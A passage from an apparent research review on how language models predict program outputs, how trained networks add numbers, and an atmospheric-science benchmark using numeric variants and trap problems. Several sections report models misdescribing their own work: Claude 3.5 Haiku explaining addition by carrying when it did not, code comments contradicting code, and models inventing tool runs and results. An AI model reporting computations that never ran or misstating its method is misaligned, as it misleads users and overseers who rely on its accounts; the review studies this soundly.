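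### Training models on records of running programs

Much of the research on output prediction uses *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Gu and colleagues had a language model write 102,000 functions and kept only those that a good programmer could work out in about a minute without notes. Their filters removed decimal arithmetic and all but the simplest sums, so the benchmark measures whether a model can follow code but does not measure numerical accuracy. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned first.

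GPT-4 made some of its mistakes on functions with only two steps. One function removes any letters "a" from the end of a text and then any letters "e". The text "xxxxaaee" doesn't end in "a", so the first step removes nothing and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is the result of doing the steps in the opposite order.

Models that were better at writing programs weren't always better at predicting their outputs. WizardCoder 34B, which is Code Llama 34B trained further on model-written examples, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with Code Llama's 53.7%, but was no better at predicting outputs.

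Researchers have since trained models on *execution traces*. A trace records each statement a program runs and the values of its variables afterwards. For the differential equation, it would show the same line repeatedly, with y at 7.68, then 4.9152, and so on. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that these models are trained to predict the next statement and the resulting values from the trace so far. A model can then predict a program's output by generating the whole trace one step at a time.

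The best-known example is Code World Model, a model with 32 billion weights that Meta presented in *CWM* (2025). According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), its training traces came from more than 120 million functions, along with thousands of software projects and contest solutions. On CRUXEval it scored below 70% when it had to give the result directly, 88% when it wrote out a full trace, and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The traces averaged 497 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the ordinary-language reasoning averaged 1,164.

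Trace training seems to improve this skill in particular. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with a smaller version of Code World Model, in which adding Python traces to its training data raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

A written trace can still contain mistakes, and a model can report the result of a run that never happened. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) notes that when training rewards only the final answer, flawed reasoning that happens to reach it earns the same reward as sound reasoning. Its method inserts checkpoints into the program and rewards the model for predicting the values at each one. In the differential equation, a checkpoint after ten steps would require the value 0.1384, so knowing that y ends near zero would not be enough. Even a perfect trace doesn't show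 how the model produced it, and finding that out requires evidence from inside the network.

Predicting one step well also doesn't ensure that a model can follow a whole run. *When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (2026) trained models on traces of Go programs that do several things at once. The models' predictions held up for about one step on average, which makes them "single-step predictors, not simulators". This was a hard test, because the order of events in such programs can vary from run to run and the traces left out some of what determines it. An ordinary numerical calculation has neither difficulty. The training data also came from only 63 programs.

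### Accuracy in 2026

The most recent results come from a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. In each case, the model predicts a program's output for two inputs, one that leads to a shorter run and one that leads to a longer run. For the longer run, it must also give the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after the loop ends. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the four models, with missing replies counted as wrong.

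| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
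| Qwen 3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With reasoning, all three models predict most outputs of the shorter runs. They do worse on the longer runs and worse still on the variables. The last two columns also require a different kind of answer, with several values in a fixed format, which may explain part of that drop.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) counted the decisions a program makes during a run, such as which branch of an "if" statement to take. Across 14 models, accuracy on CRUXEval programs dropped significantly as the count rose to three, but Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall. These programs are very short, so the result doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro could follow thousands of steps.

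### Whether models only run out of working space

A model may have learned the right procedure but be unable to carry out all its steps, just as a person who understands multiplication would fail at a thousand multiplications in their head. If so, failing on long programs is not evidence that the model lacks a general procedure.

The formula for random tests supports the objection when applied to steps instead of tests. If a model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A model with a correct procedure and a small error rate would therefore fail on most long programs.

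Room to write clearly matters. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, turning up reasoning raised overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the failures without reasoning must therefore reflect a limit on how much a model can work out before it answers. (The providers' reasoning settings may change more than the length of the reasoning, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of space alone.)

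But a lack of working space can't explain GPT-4's mistake with the two letters, or the drop in accuracy on altered algorithms, which were no longer than the originals. Writing out more steps didn't always help either. When La Malfa and colleagues told GPT-4 to simulate nested loops instruction by instruction, its accuracy fell. They found that it had been guessing the results correctly from patterns, and the new instructions steered it away from doing so. The differential equation could also help separate the explanations. If a model answered correctly with a step size of 0.36 but failed with a step size of 2.5, the length of the calculation could not explain the failure, because the first run has 205 steps and the second has 29.

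The number of steps a program runs can also be a poor guide to how hard its output is to predict. One program in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251,502. After one, two and three repetitions the total is 2, 6 and 12, and after m repetitions it is m × (m + 1). A model that uses this pattern needs only a few steps and one multiplication, 501 × 502, so a correct prediction would not show that it can keep track of 1,002 steps.

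The same example casts doubt on the idea that models fail mostly through random slips. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on the shorter runs and 77% on the longer ones. The shorter input in the example has five characters. If every error were an independent slip, a model with a 93% chance of getting five steps right would have less than one chance in a million of getting 1,002 right. The comparison is rough because run lengths vary, but it suggests that many errors on short runs come from misreading the program, or that the model finds shortcuts through the long ones.

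Chen and colleagues examined the effect of run length more carefully by comparing 2,397 pairs of predictions. In each pair, a model saw the same Python program with two inputs, one producing a shorter run and the other a longer one. The model was right only on the shorter run in 528 pairs and only on the longer run in 147, so longer runs were harder overall. However, the inputs that produce longer runs can also lead to different branches, larger numbers and longer answers. When the researchers compared predictions for the same kind of question and the same model, they found no clear sign that run length by itself raised the error rate.

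The hardest programs in the benchmark came from NetworkX, a published Python library for analysing networks. The benchmark includes 30 inputs for a NetworkX routine that finds the cheapest way to move goods through a network, with four questions about each input. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and the other six combinations of model and reasoning setting answered none correctly. Chen and colleagues caution that one routine can't represent library code in general. Because almost every answer was wrong, the results also can't show whether the models misunderstood the routine or understood it but lost track of the steps.

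## How trained networks add numbers

Researchers have looked inside neural networks to see how they add numbers, a much simpler calculation than routing goods through a network. They usually start by looking for a pattern in the numbers that the neural network computes on the way to an answer. Then they alter those numbers and check whether the answer changes as the pattern predicts. Without this second step, they couldn't tell whether the neural network uses the pattern or only contains it.

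### A small network that adds on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and a sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 55 comes after 54. Nobody gave it the rules of addition either, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

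There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and held out the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the held-out pairs, much as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

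Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the network's weights how the trained network adds. It places each number on a dial and adds by turning the dial. In fact it uses five dials, which differ in how far they turn for each unit. On dial k, adding 1 turns the pointer by k/113 of a full circle, and the network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add a and b, it does the following:

1. For each dial, it converts a and b into the sine and cosine of their angles, 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
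2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) on each dial and adds up the results.
4. It gives the answer with the highest total.

Here the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. A network that calculated perfectly would therefore need only one dial, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the next best. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71 if all the dials are weighted equally, although in the real network their weights differ somewhat.

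| Dial | 13 (correct) | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| k = 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| k = 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| k = 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| k = 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

On the first dial, 21 scores almost as well as 13, and a small error could make it score higher. With all five dials, no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

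The network's weights fit this description closely. The identity requires its two products to be multiplied by numbers of equal size and opposite sign, and for k = 14 the network used 44.6 and −43.6. The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its answers significantly worse, while removing everything except the five made them better. When Nanda and colleagues blocked the ten internal signals that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

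Two newer studies of small networks found similar mechanisms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. Keeping only the average and five wave patterns in one part of the network preserved its performance, and the network needed those patterns to perform well. *Assign and Add* (2026) gave a network the same sums written with numbers and with variables that stood for numbers. The network's internal signals just before the final stage of the calculation were similar for both versions, which suggests that it uses the same mechanism to add them.

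### What was happening before the jump

The same analysis explains the delay. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network saved during training, removed the five frequencies from their output, and measured the effect on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising the pairs and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them worsened performance more and more, even though held-out performance hardly changed. The network was building the general method while it still had the memorised answers. It then lost the memorised answers, and held-out accuracy jumped.

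The training procedure caused this last step through *weight decay*, which constantly pushes the weights towards zero. This favours the dial method because it needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and training and held-out performance improved together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that experiments confirmed two further effects predicted by this account of competing mechanisms.

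A held-out test at pass 5,000 would have correctly shown that the network could not yet add unseen pairs, but it would not have shown that a general method was forming. The internal measurements did show this, but Nanda and colleagues could make them only because they had already worked out the finished method. They still could not predict when the jump would come.

### When every input can be checked

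The network accepts only 12,769 inputs, and a computer can run them all in moments, so the underdetermination argument does not apply here. A tester can check whether the network is right on any input without knowing anything about dials.

The full check is better evidence of correctness than the analysis of the weights. The cosine formula gives the right answer for every pair, but it accounts for only 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The other 5% could, in principle, make the network choose a wrong answer when the top scores are close, and "nearly 100%" leaves room for a few mistakes.

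A full check doesn't show which method a network uses. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods that transformers learn for modular addition: "Clock", which resembles the dials above, and "Pizza", a less familiar procedure that also uses circles. Two networks could give the same answers for all 12,769 pairs while using different methods. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the sums, but it does to someone who wants to know what would happen after a change, such as more training or a larger range of numbers.

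### Many small rules in Llama 3

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues found their "bag of heuristics" mainly in Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights. They used problems with the four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, and kept only those whose answers the model writes as one token.

The researchers located the neurons that matter most for the answer. A neuron computes one number, which can be high for some inputs and low for others. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these followed a rule a person could recognise. In the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, when the answer has a particular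 tens digit, or when both inputs are the same. Each neuron raises the score of the right answer, 158, only slightly, but together they put it ahead of the alternatives.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In a second experiment, they worked out which rules should apply to a particular problem and switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

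They also tracked the rules during the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. The rules built up gradually, and at every stage examined, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. They found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier method, whereas the small network memorised first and generalised later.

### A trigonometric method in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

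In all three models, the researchers found that a number's internal representation combines a straight line with four circles. The line represents roughly how large the number is. The circles work like dials that complete a full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units, so the position on the 10-unit circle gives the last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To calculate 36 + 59, the model would combine the two numbers' representations into one for 95. On the 10-unit circle, moving 9 steps on from 6 leads to 5.

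Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J a sum, such as 12 + 59, and replacing its internal representation of 12 with one for 36. If the model uses that representation, its score for 95, the new correct answer, should rise. Inserting the model's own representation of 36 raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34 on average. A representation calculated from the nine-term helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. When the researchers fitted the helix formula to 80% of the numbers, it still worked for the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the formula had no effect.

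The dials may be there because the line is too imprecise. The line fitted GPT-J's representations almost perfectly, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark used it alone to add numbers with sums up to 100, it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the layers of GPT-J that turn the representations of the two numbers into one for the sum, but they could not isolate the calculation those layers perform. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network. The helix for the sum explained Llama's answers less well than those of the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses additional methods.

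### What Claude said it did

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model and used it to identify which internal signals led to the answer. They also mapped how these signals respond to all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

They found two calculations running side by side. One estimates the sum as a number near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a signal that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, as in a small lookup table for single digits. Combining the two gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

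When the researchers suppressed the signal for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over several neighbouring numbers, as they would if only the rough estimate were left. The same signal was active in very different texts. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict a publication year from a journal's volume number and the year the journal began. Replacing it with the signal for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

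The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the trace showed the two parallel calculations. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. So a tester can't treat a model's description of its method as evidence that it used that method. Trusting the description would be a serious mistake here, because carrying works for numbers of any length, while the traced method depends on how good the rough estimate is.

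### Whether the accounts conflict

The accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever an answer ends in 5 follows a simple rule, so it fits the bag-of-heuristics account. Its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it fits a trigonometric method that uses a period of 10. The rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar role to the helix's linear component and to the neurons that respond to a range of answers.

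Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use wave patterns but still consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't follow a regularly repeating pattern, and neither do some signals in Claude, such as one for sums beginning with 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues started from the neurons that promote the answer.

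More recent work on Llama 3.1 8B supports the idea of a reusable adding mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied questions about hours, days and months. Six months after August is February, because 8 + 6 is 14 and 14 − 12 is 2. Llama first computes the ordinary sum, using wave patterns suited to decimal numbers, and then converts it to the right month, whereas the small network did the equivalent calculation with 113 in one step. Llama uses the same mechanism for hours and days, and the study isolated 28 neurons that contribute to it. The study doesn't assume that other models work this way.

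### Can a set of heuristics be a general procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. A model built from heuristics could still have a general procedure, because several incomplete rules can together give the right answer on every input.

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two calculations, one that finds the last digit of the sum and one that roughly estimates the sum. Neither could add two numbers by itself, but together they form a general procedure for numbers from 0 to 99 if the last digit is always right and the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only the true sum can have the right last digit and be less than 5 away from the estimate.

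Such a method would often miss by exactly 10, because when the estimate is off by more than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is usually 10 too high or too low. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model was forgetting to carry. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they weren't. The researchers instead attribute the errors to the final step, in which the model turns its representation of the sum into an answer, because numbers 10 above and below the right one also get high scores there.

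Llama 3 8B's accuracy, which was 97% for addition and 84% for multiplication, is therefore the evidence against a general procedure, since the existence of the heuristics doesn't settle the matter. The 97% figure isn't conclusive either, because a network can make errors by carrying out a correct method imprecisely. Nikankin and colleagues compared problems that the model got right with problems it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. This means the model had rules for the problems it got wrong, but they supported the right answer too weakly.

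The name for a method is also a poor guide to its reliability. GPT-J, whose method Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as an algorithm, got almost a fifth of the two-digit sums wrong. Llama 3 8B, which uses a bag of heuristics, got 3% wrong over a wider range. A tester can again run every case for ranges this small, since there are only 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300.

### Longer numbers

None of these accounts of language models explains how they add numbers that take more than one token. Llama 3 represents every number up to 999 as a single token, and GPT-J's limit is 361. To add larger numbers, a model has to combine several pieces of each number and carry between them.

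GPT-J shows signs of trouble even below the limit. It represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones, with a sharp break at 100. Nikankin and colleagues measured its accuracy at 23% on sums of numbers from 0 to 300, far below the 80.5% for numbers under 100. The wording of the questions accounts for some of the low accuracy, because Kantamneni and Tegmark improved the results significantly by adding an instruction.

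The method with a rough estimate becomes harder to use as sums grow, because the estimate's error must stay below 5. An estimate accurate to within 2% is good enough for sums under 250, but sums around a million require accuracy to within five parts in a million. A model that adds numbers this large must either estimate far more precisely or use another method, such as working digit by digit. Models that read each digit as a separate token, such as Gemma 2 9B, also need extra steps to assemble a number. *Clustering and Alignment* cites 2024 work by Quirke and Barez, in which transformers split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different methods for different positions.

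For long numbers, a tester can no longer run every case, and random sums are a weak test of carrying. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens in about one column out of ten. If a tester draws pairs of eight-digit numbers at random, a carry that starts in the last column will run through the other seven about once in 22 million draws. The tester would need about three times as many draws, or 67 million, for a 95% chance of including such a carry.

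Adversarial inputs can directly test whether a model carries correctly across many columns. For example, 47,261,835 + 52,738,164 is 99,999,999, while 47,261,835 + 52,738,165 is 100,000,000. Adding 1 to the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. This is especially hard for a model that must answer immediately, because it writes the first digit first and that digit depends on the last column. A method that looks only a few columns to the right would begin both answers the same way, so it would get at least one of them wrong.

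## Scientific problems with changed numbers and misleading conditions

A model that writes a program can leave the arithmetic to the computer, but it still has to choose the formula. The formula it remembers from a textbook may not suit the conditions in a new problem. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models on problems with new numbers and problems with new conditions.

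Their benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, has 436 atmospheric-science problems from 13 textbooks. One treats the air over a city as a box, 13 km long in the direction of the wind and 1.5 km high. The wind blows at 4 metres per second and brings in air with 10 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre. The city adds 4.5 micrograms per square metre every second. If the air in the box is well mixed, the concentration is

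c = b + qL / (uH),

where b is the incoming concentration, q the emission rate, L the length of the box, u the wind speed and H the height. This gives 10 + 4.5 × 13,000 / (4 × 1,500), or 19.75 micrograms per cubic metre.

The model receives only the problem and must write a Python function named `solve`, which takes the given values as inputs and calculates the answer. The function's answer passes if it is within 5% of the reference. When a problem asks for several quantities, all must pass. If the code doesn't run, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in total, but it can't retry if the code runs and gives a wrong answer.

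### Certifying the answers and changing the numbers

No library has a function for each of these problems, so every problem needed its own reference program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote these programs from the problem text alone, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved the same problems independently. All three had to agree with the textbook's printed answer or, if the book gave none, with one another. An expert rederived the calculation for every problem that passed. An automatic check also looked for reference programs that stored an answer or ignored one of their inputs.

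The printed answers are an important safeguard because models can agree on a wrong value. In one problem about the effect of the Earth's rotation on gravity, 27 of 48 attempts gave exactly half the correct answer and only 8 gave the correct one, so a majority vote would have made the wrong value the reference answer.

Ran and colleagues also removed formulas and well-known constants from 169 of the problems, so that models had to supply them. On those problems, GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored 1.8 points lower after the change, while Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, scored 18.5 points lower.

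A *numeric variant* is the same problem with new numbers and a recomputed answer. One variant of the city problem has a length of 10.524 km, a height of 1.77 km, a wind speed of 3.205 metres per second and new pollution values. Its answer is 18.15. A model that repeated the textbook answer of 19.75 from memory would fail, because that is 9% too high.

A program drew new values for each variant, and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the text around them, while physical constants stayed fixed. Each new value had to appear in the text, the answer had to change, and models from the other two developers reviewed the result. This produced five variants for each of 346 problems, or 1,730 in total. The other 90 problems had inputs that could not safely change. Every problem also got five rewordings with the original numbers, which added 2,180 tests.

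### Programs, prose and multiple choice

The study tested nine models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, which makes 16 configurations. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored highest, at 97.6%, and Qwen 2.5 72B lowest, at 41.1%. Reasoning raised each of the seven models' scores by 3 to 14 points.

Six configurations also answered the problems in prose, without a program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

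| Configuration | With a program | In prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 90.8 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, no reasoning | 79.4 | 80.3 |

The differences are small, and two configurations did slightly better in prose. Arithmetic was therefore not the main obstacle on textbook problems of this size. Long calculations are an exception. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 with reasoning ran out of space seven times across three problems, but it could solve the same problems with short programs.

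A program can also repeat a calculation until the answer settles. One problem is to find the diameter of an electrically charged particle, using a formula with a correction that itself depends on the diameter. In one prose attempt, GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote the correct formula but substituted a value only once, and answered 178.7 nanometres instead of 151.6. But being able to repeat the calculation made little difference overall even on this problem, where programs passed 13 of 18 attempts and prose passed 12. Some models wrote programs that used the same wrong method.

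The form of the question mattered much more when the models could see possible answers. Ran and colleagues tested models with and without the answer options on 670 four-option questions from AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option for 94.5% of the questions, but its programs got only 60.0% right.

Lucky guesses explain a little of this gap. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, it scores p = k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives (p − ¼) / (1 − ¼), which reduces 94.5% to 92.7%. Near misses explain a little more, because accepting programs whose answers are within 20% of the reference raises their score to 61.9%. With both corrections, the gap is 30.8 points.

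Wrong answer keys account for about half of the remaining gap. The 670 questions came from 67 templates, and an audit found faults in 19 of them. When the key is wrong, a correct program is marked as failing, but a model that sees the options can still pick the one listed as correct. Without the faulty templates, the gap falls to 15.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.1 for GPT-5.5 and 26.7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

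Ran and colleagues report that multiple choice inflates scores by 12 to 39 points, but the upper part of that range includes the effect of the faulty answer keys. A better estimate of the effect of showing the options is 12 to 27 points, although it comes from only three models. The effect is visible in some answers, where the model calculates a badly wrong value, writes that it isn't among the options, and chooses the nearest one. The correction for guessing assumes that such a choice is right only a quarter of the time.

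### No significant drop on new numbers

Ran and colleagues measured the effect of new numbers by comparing each of the 346 problems with its variants. They counted the original as solved if a model got it right in at least two of three runs, and the variants as solved if it got at least three of the five right. Scores on the variants ranged from 2.9 points lower than on the originals, for Qwen 3.5 9B with reasoning, to 2.6 points higher, for DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning. Ten configurations did worse on the new numbers and six did better.

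The strongest sign of a real drop came from Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with reasoning switched on. It solved nine problems but failed their variants, and did the reverse for one. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 2.1% of the time. But with 16 comparisons, such a split is more likely to appear by chance in at least one. Correcting for this raises the figure to 34%, so the drop isn't significant. The rewordings produced no significant drop either.

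Ran and colleagues call the result a *bounded null*, meaning that they found no significant difference and can put an upper limit on any difference they might have missed. The 95% confidence intervals extend between 1.0 and 4.2 points on either side of the measured change, with a median of 2.0, so a typical comparison could miss a drop of about two points. The data are compatible with a drop of up to 1.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.9 for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, but up to 5.9 for Qwen 3.5 9B without it.

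This result rules out remembered answers as the source of a large part of the scores. A lookup table of textbook answers would pass every original problem and almost none of the variants. Familiar numbers could still give a small advantage.

A model can also pass numeric variants by remembering the method. The formula for the city works for any length and wind speed, so a model that had memorised the textbook's solution would pass all five variants. The `solve` function takes the numbers as inputs, so a correct function for the original problem would also return the correct answer for a variant, given the variant's numbers. A numeric variant therefore tests mainly whether the model can write an equivalent program again.

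The new numbers also seem to be close to the old ones. In the three examples that Ran and colleagues print, every new value is within 20% of the original. Inputs this close to the originals are barely shifted, even if they are held out, and a formula that works only in a limited range could pass them all. The scoring is also lenient, because a model that failed two of a problem's five variants would still show no drop on that problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to review the variants, and rejected variants had to be remade, so the review may have removed some that those two models would have got wrong.

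A more direct check for memorisation is to count how many failed attempts at variants repeat the answer to the original problem. Of 10,430 failed attempts, 173 (1.7%) did. On one problem, the right answer had changed from 680.5 to 741.3, yet 12 of the 16 configurations gave the old value at least once. At least two configurations repeated the old answer on each of 12 problems, half of which came from *Practical Meteorology*, a freely downloadable textbook. So the models had memorised some answers, but too few to affect the comparison much. Removing all the suspect problems changed Kimi K2.6's drop only from 2.3 to 2.2 points.

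### Two balls that start too close together

New conditions can make a remembered formula wrong. Ran and colleagues built 67 "trap" problems, each by changing one detail of an original problem so that its usual method gives a predictable wrong answer. The wrong answer always differed from the right one by at least 13%, so it fell outside the 5% tolerance, unlike the result of using the wrong divisor in the variance example.

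In the clearest case, two balls, each 4 cm across, lie on a frictionless surface at 43° north with their centres 8 cm apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other with equal speeds, and the model must find the speed at which they just miss. They can miss because the Earth's rotation makes each moving ball curve to its right. The strength of this effect at a given latitude is f, which is about 0.0001 per second here.

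The usual method treats the sideways movement as small. With S for the starting distance, d for the diameter and v for the speed, it goes as follows:

1. Each ball travels half the distance, which takes S/(2v).
2. Meanwhile it accelerates sideways at fv, so it drifts by half of fv times the time squared, or fS²/(8v).
3. The balls drift in opposite directions, so they pass fS²/(4v) apart.
4. They just miss if this distance equals d, which gives v = fS²/(4d).

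The result is 3.98 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second, or about 1.4 cm an hour. But at that speed each ball would drift 2 cm sideways while moving 4 cm forward, so the drift isn't small compared with the forward motion. The balls actually travel along circles. Relative to the first ball, the second follows a circle of radius 2v/f, whose centre is √(S² + (2v/f)²) from the first ball. The closest approach is that distance minus the radius.

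At the correct speed, 2.98 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second, the radius is 6 cm. The centre is √(8² + 6²) = 10 cm away, so the balls come within 10 − 6 = 4 cm of each other, which is exactly one diameter. At the speed the usual method gives, the radius is 8 cm and the closest approach is √(8² + 8²) − 8 ≈ 3.3 cm, which is less than one diameter, so the balls collide.

The exact formula is v = f(S² − d²)/(4d). If the balls started a metre apart, the two formulas would differ by only 0.16%, so a numeric variant with the balls 80 cm or 120 cm apart would not show which formula a model used.

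Nine configurations attempted the trap three times each, and 5 of the 27 attempts were right. Another 18, from seven of the configurations, gave the exact value that the usual method predicts. Those seven had solved the original problem, so they could account for the effect of the Earth's rotation but failed to detect that the approximation no longer held.

One simpler trap changes "east wind", the meteorologists' term for a wind from the east, to "eastward wind", which blows toward the east. The change reverses the sign of the answer, but models kept the old sign in 8 of 27 attempts. The hardest type of trap pushed an approximation outside its valid range, as with the balls, and models answered correctly in 42% of attempts. They answered correctly in 87% of attempts at traps about which kind of average to use.

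### Claims that the calculation doesn't support

In one trap about averages, the formula requires the flow of heat at the ground, but the problem gives the average over a layer of air, which is half as large. GPT-5.5 without reasoning correctly described the number as a layer average in a code comment, but its code used the number as the value at the ground. Its answer was 2.80 metres per second instead of 3.53. Someone who read only the comment would have thought that the program handled the condition.

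Models also misnamed their methods. One problem asks how far downwind people could smell a factory's emissions and specifies a set of coefficients named after Turner. In 23 prose answers, models used a different set, named after Briggs, and 21 of those answers explicitly but wrongly called the coefficients Turner's. Ran and colleagues leave this problem out of their evidence about the limits of the models' ability because several published formulas exist for the same charts.

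In the most serious cases, a model reported the result of a calculation that no computer had carried out. ClimateGPT-70B, a model specially trained on climate science, ended one answer with what looked like the record of a grading tool running its program and returning 1.5 × 10⁶. The tool didn't exist, and when Ran and colleagues ran the program, it returned 5 × 10⁻⁶, the right answer. The invented result was 300 billion times too large, but the answer passed because the benchmark grades what the program returns.

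An invented result can also be nearly right. Qwen 3.6 27B predicted nine outputs and wrote that its code had produced them, but running the code gave values that differed from the seventh digit on.

Ran and colleagues searched about 21,000 answers for invented runs and confirmed ten, or roughly one in 2,000. The answers came from eight configurations, each of which attempted 436 problems three times with a program and three times in prose. The two ClimateGPT models produced eight of the invented runs and Qwen 3.6 27B produced two. The search found none from GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash. The true rate could be higher, because the search relied on particular wording and did not cover the models' reasoning. A user who receives only prose has no program to run and so can't easily spot an invented run.

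### Stiff equations and the choice of solver

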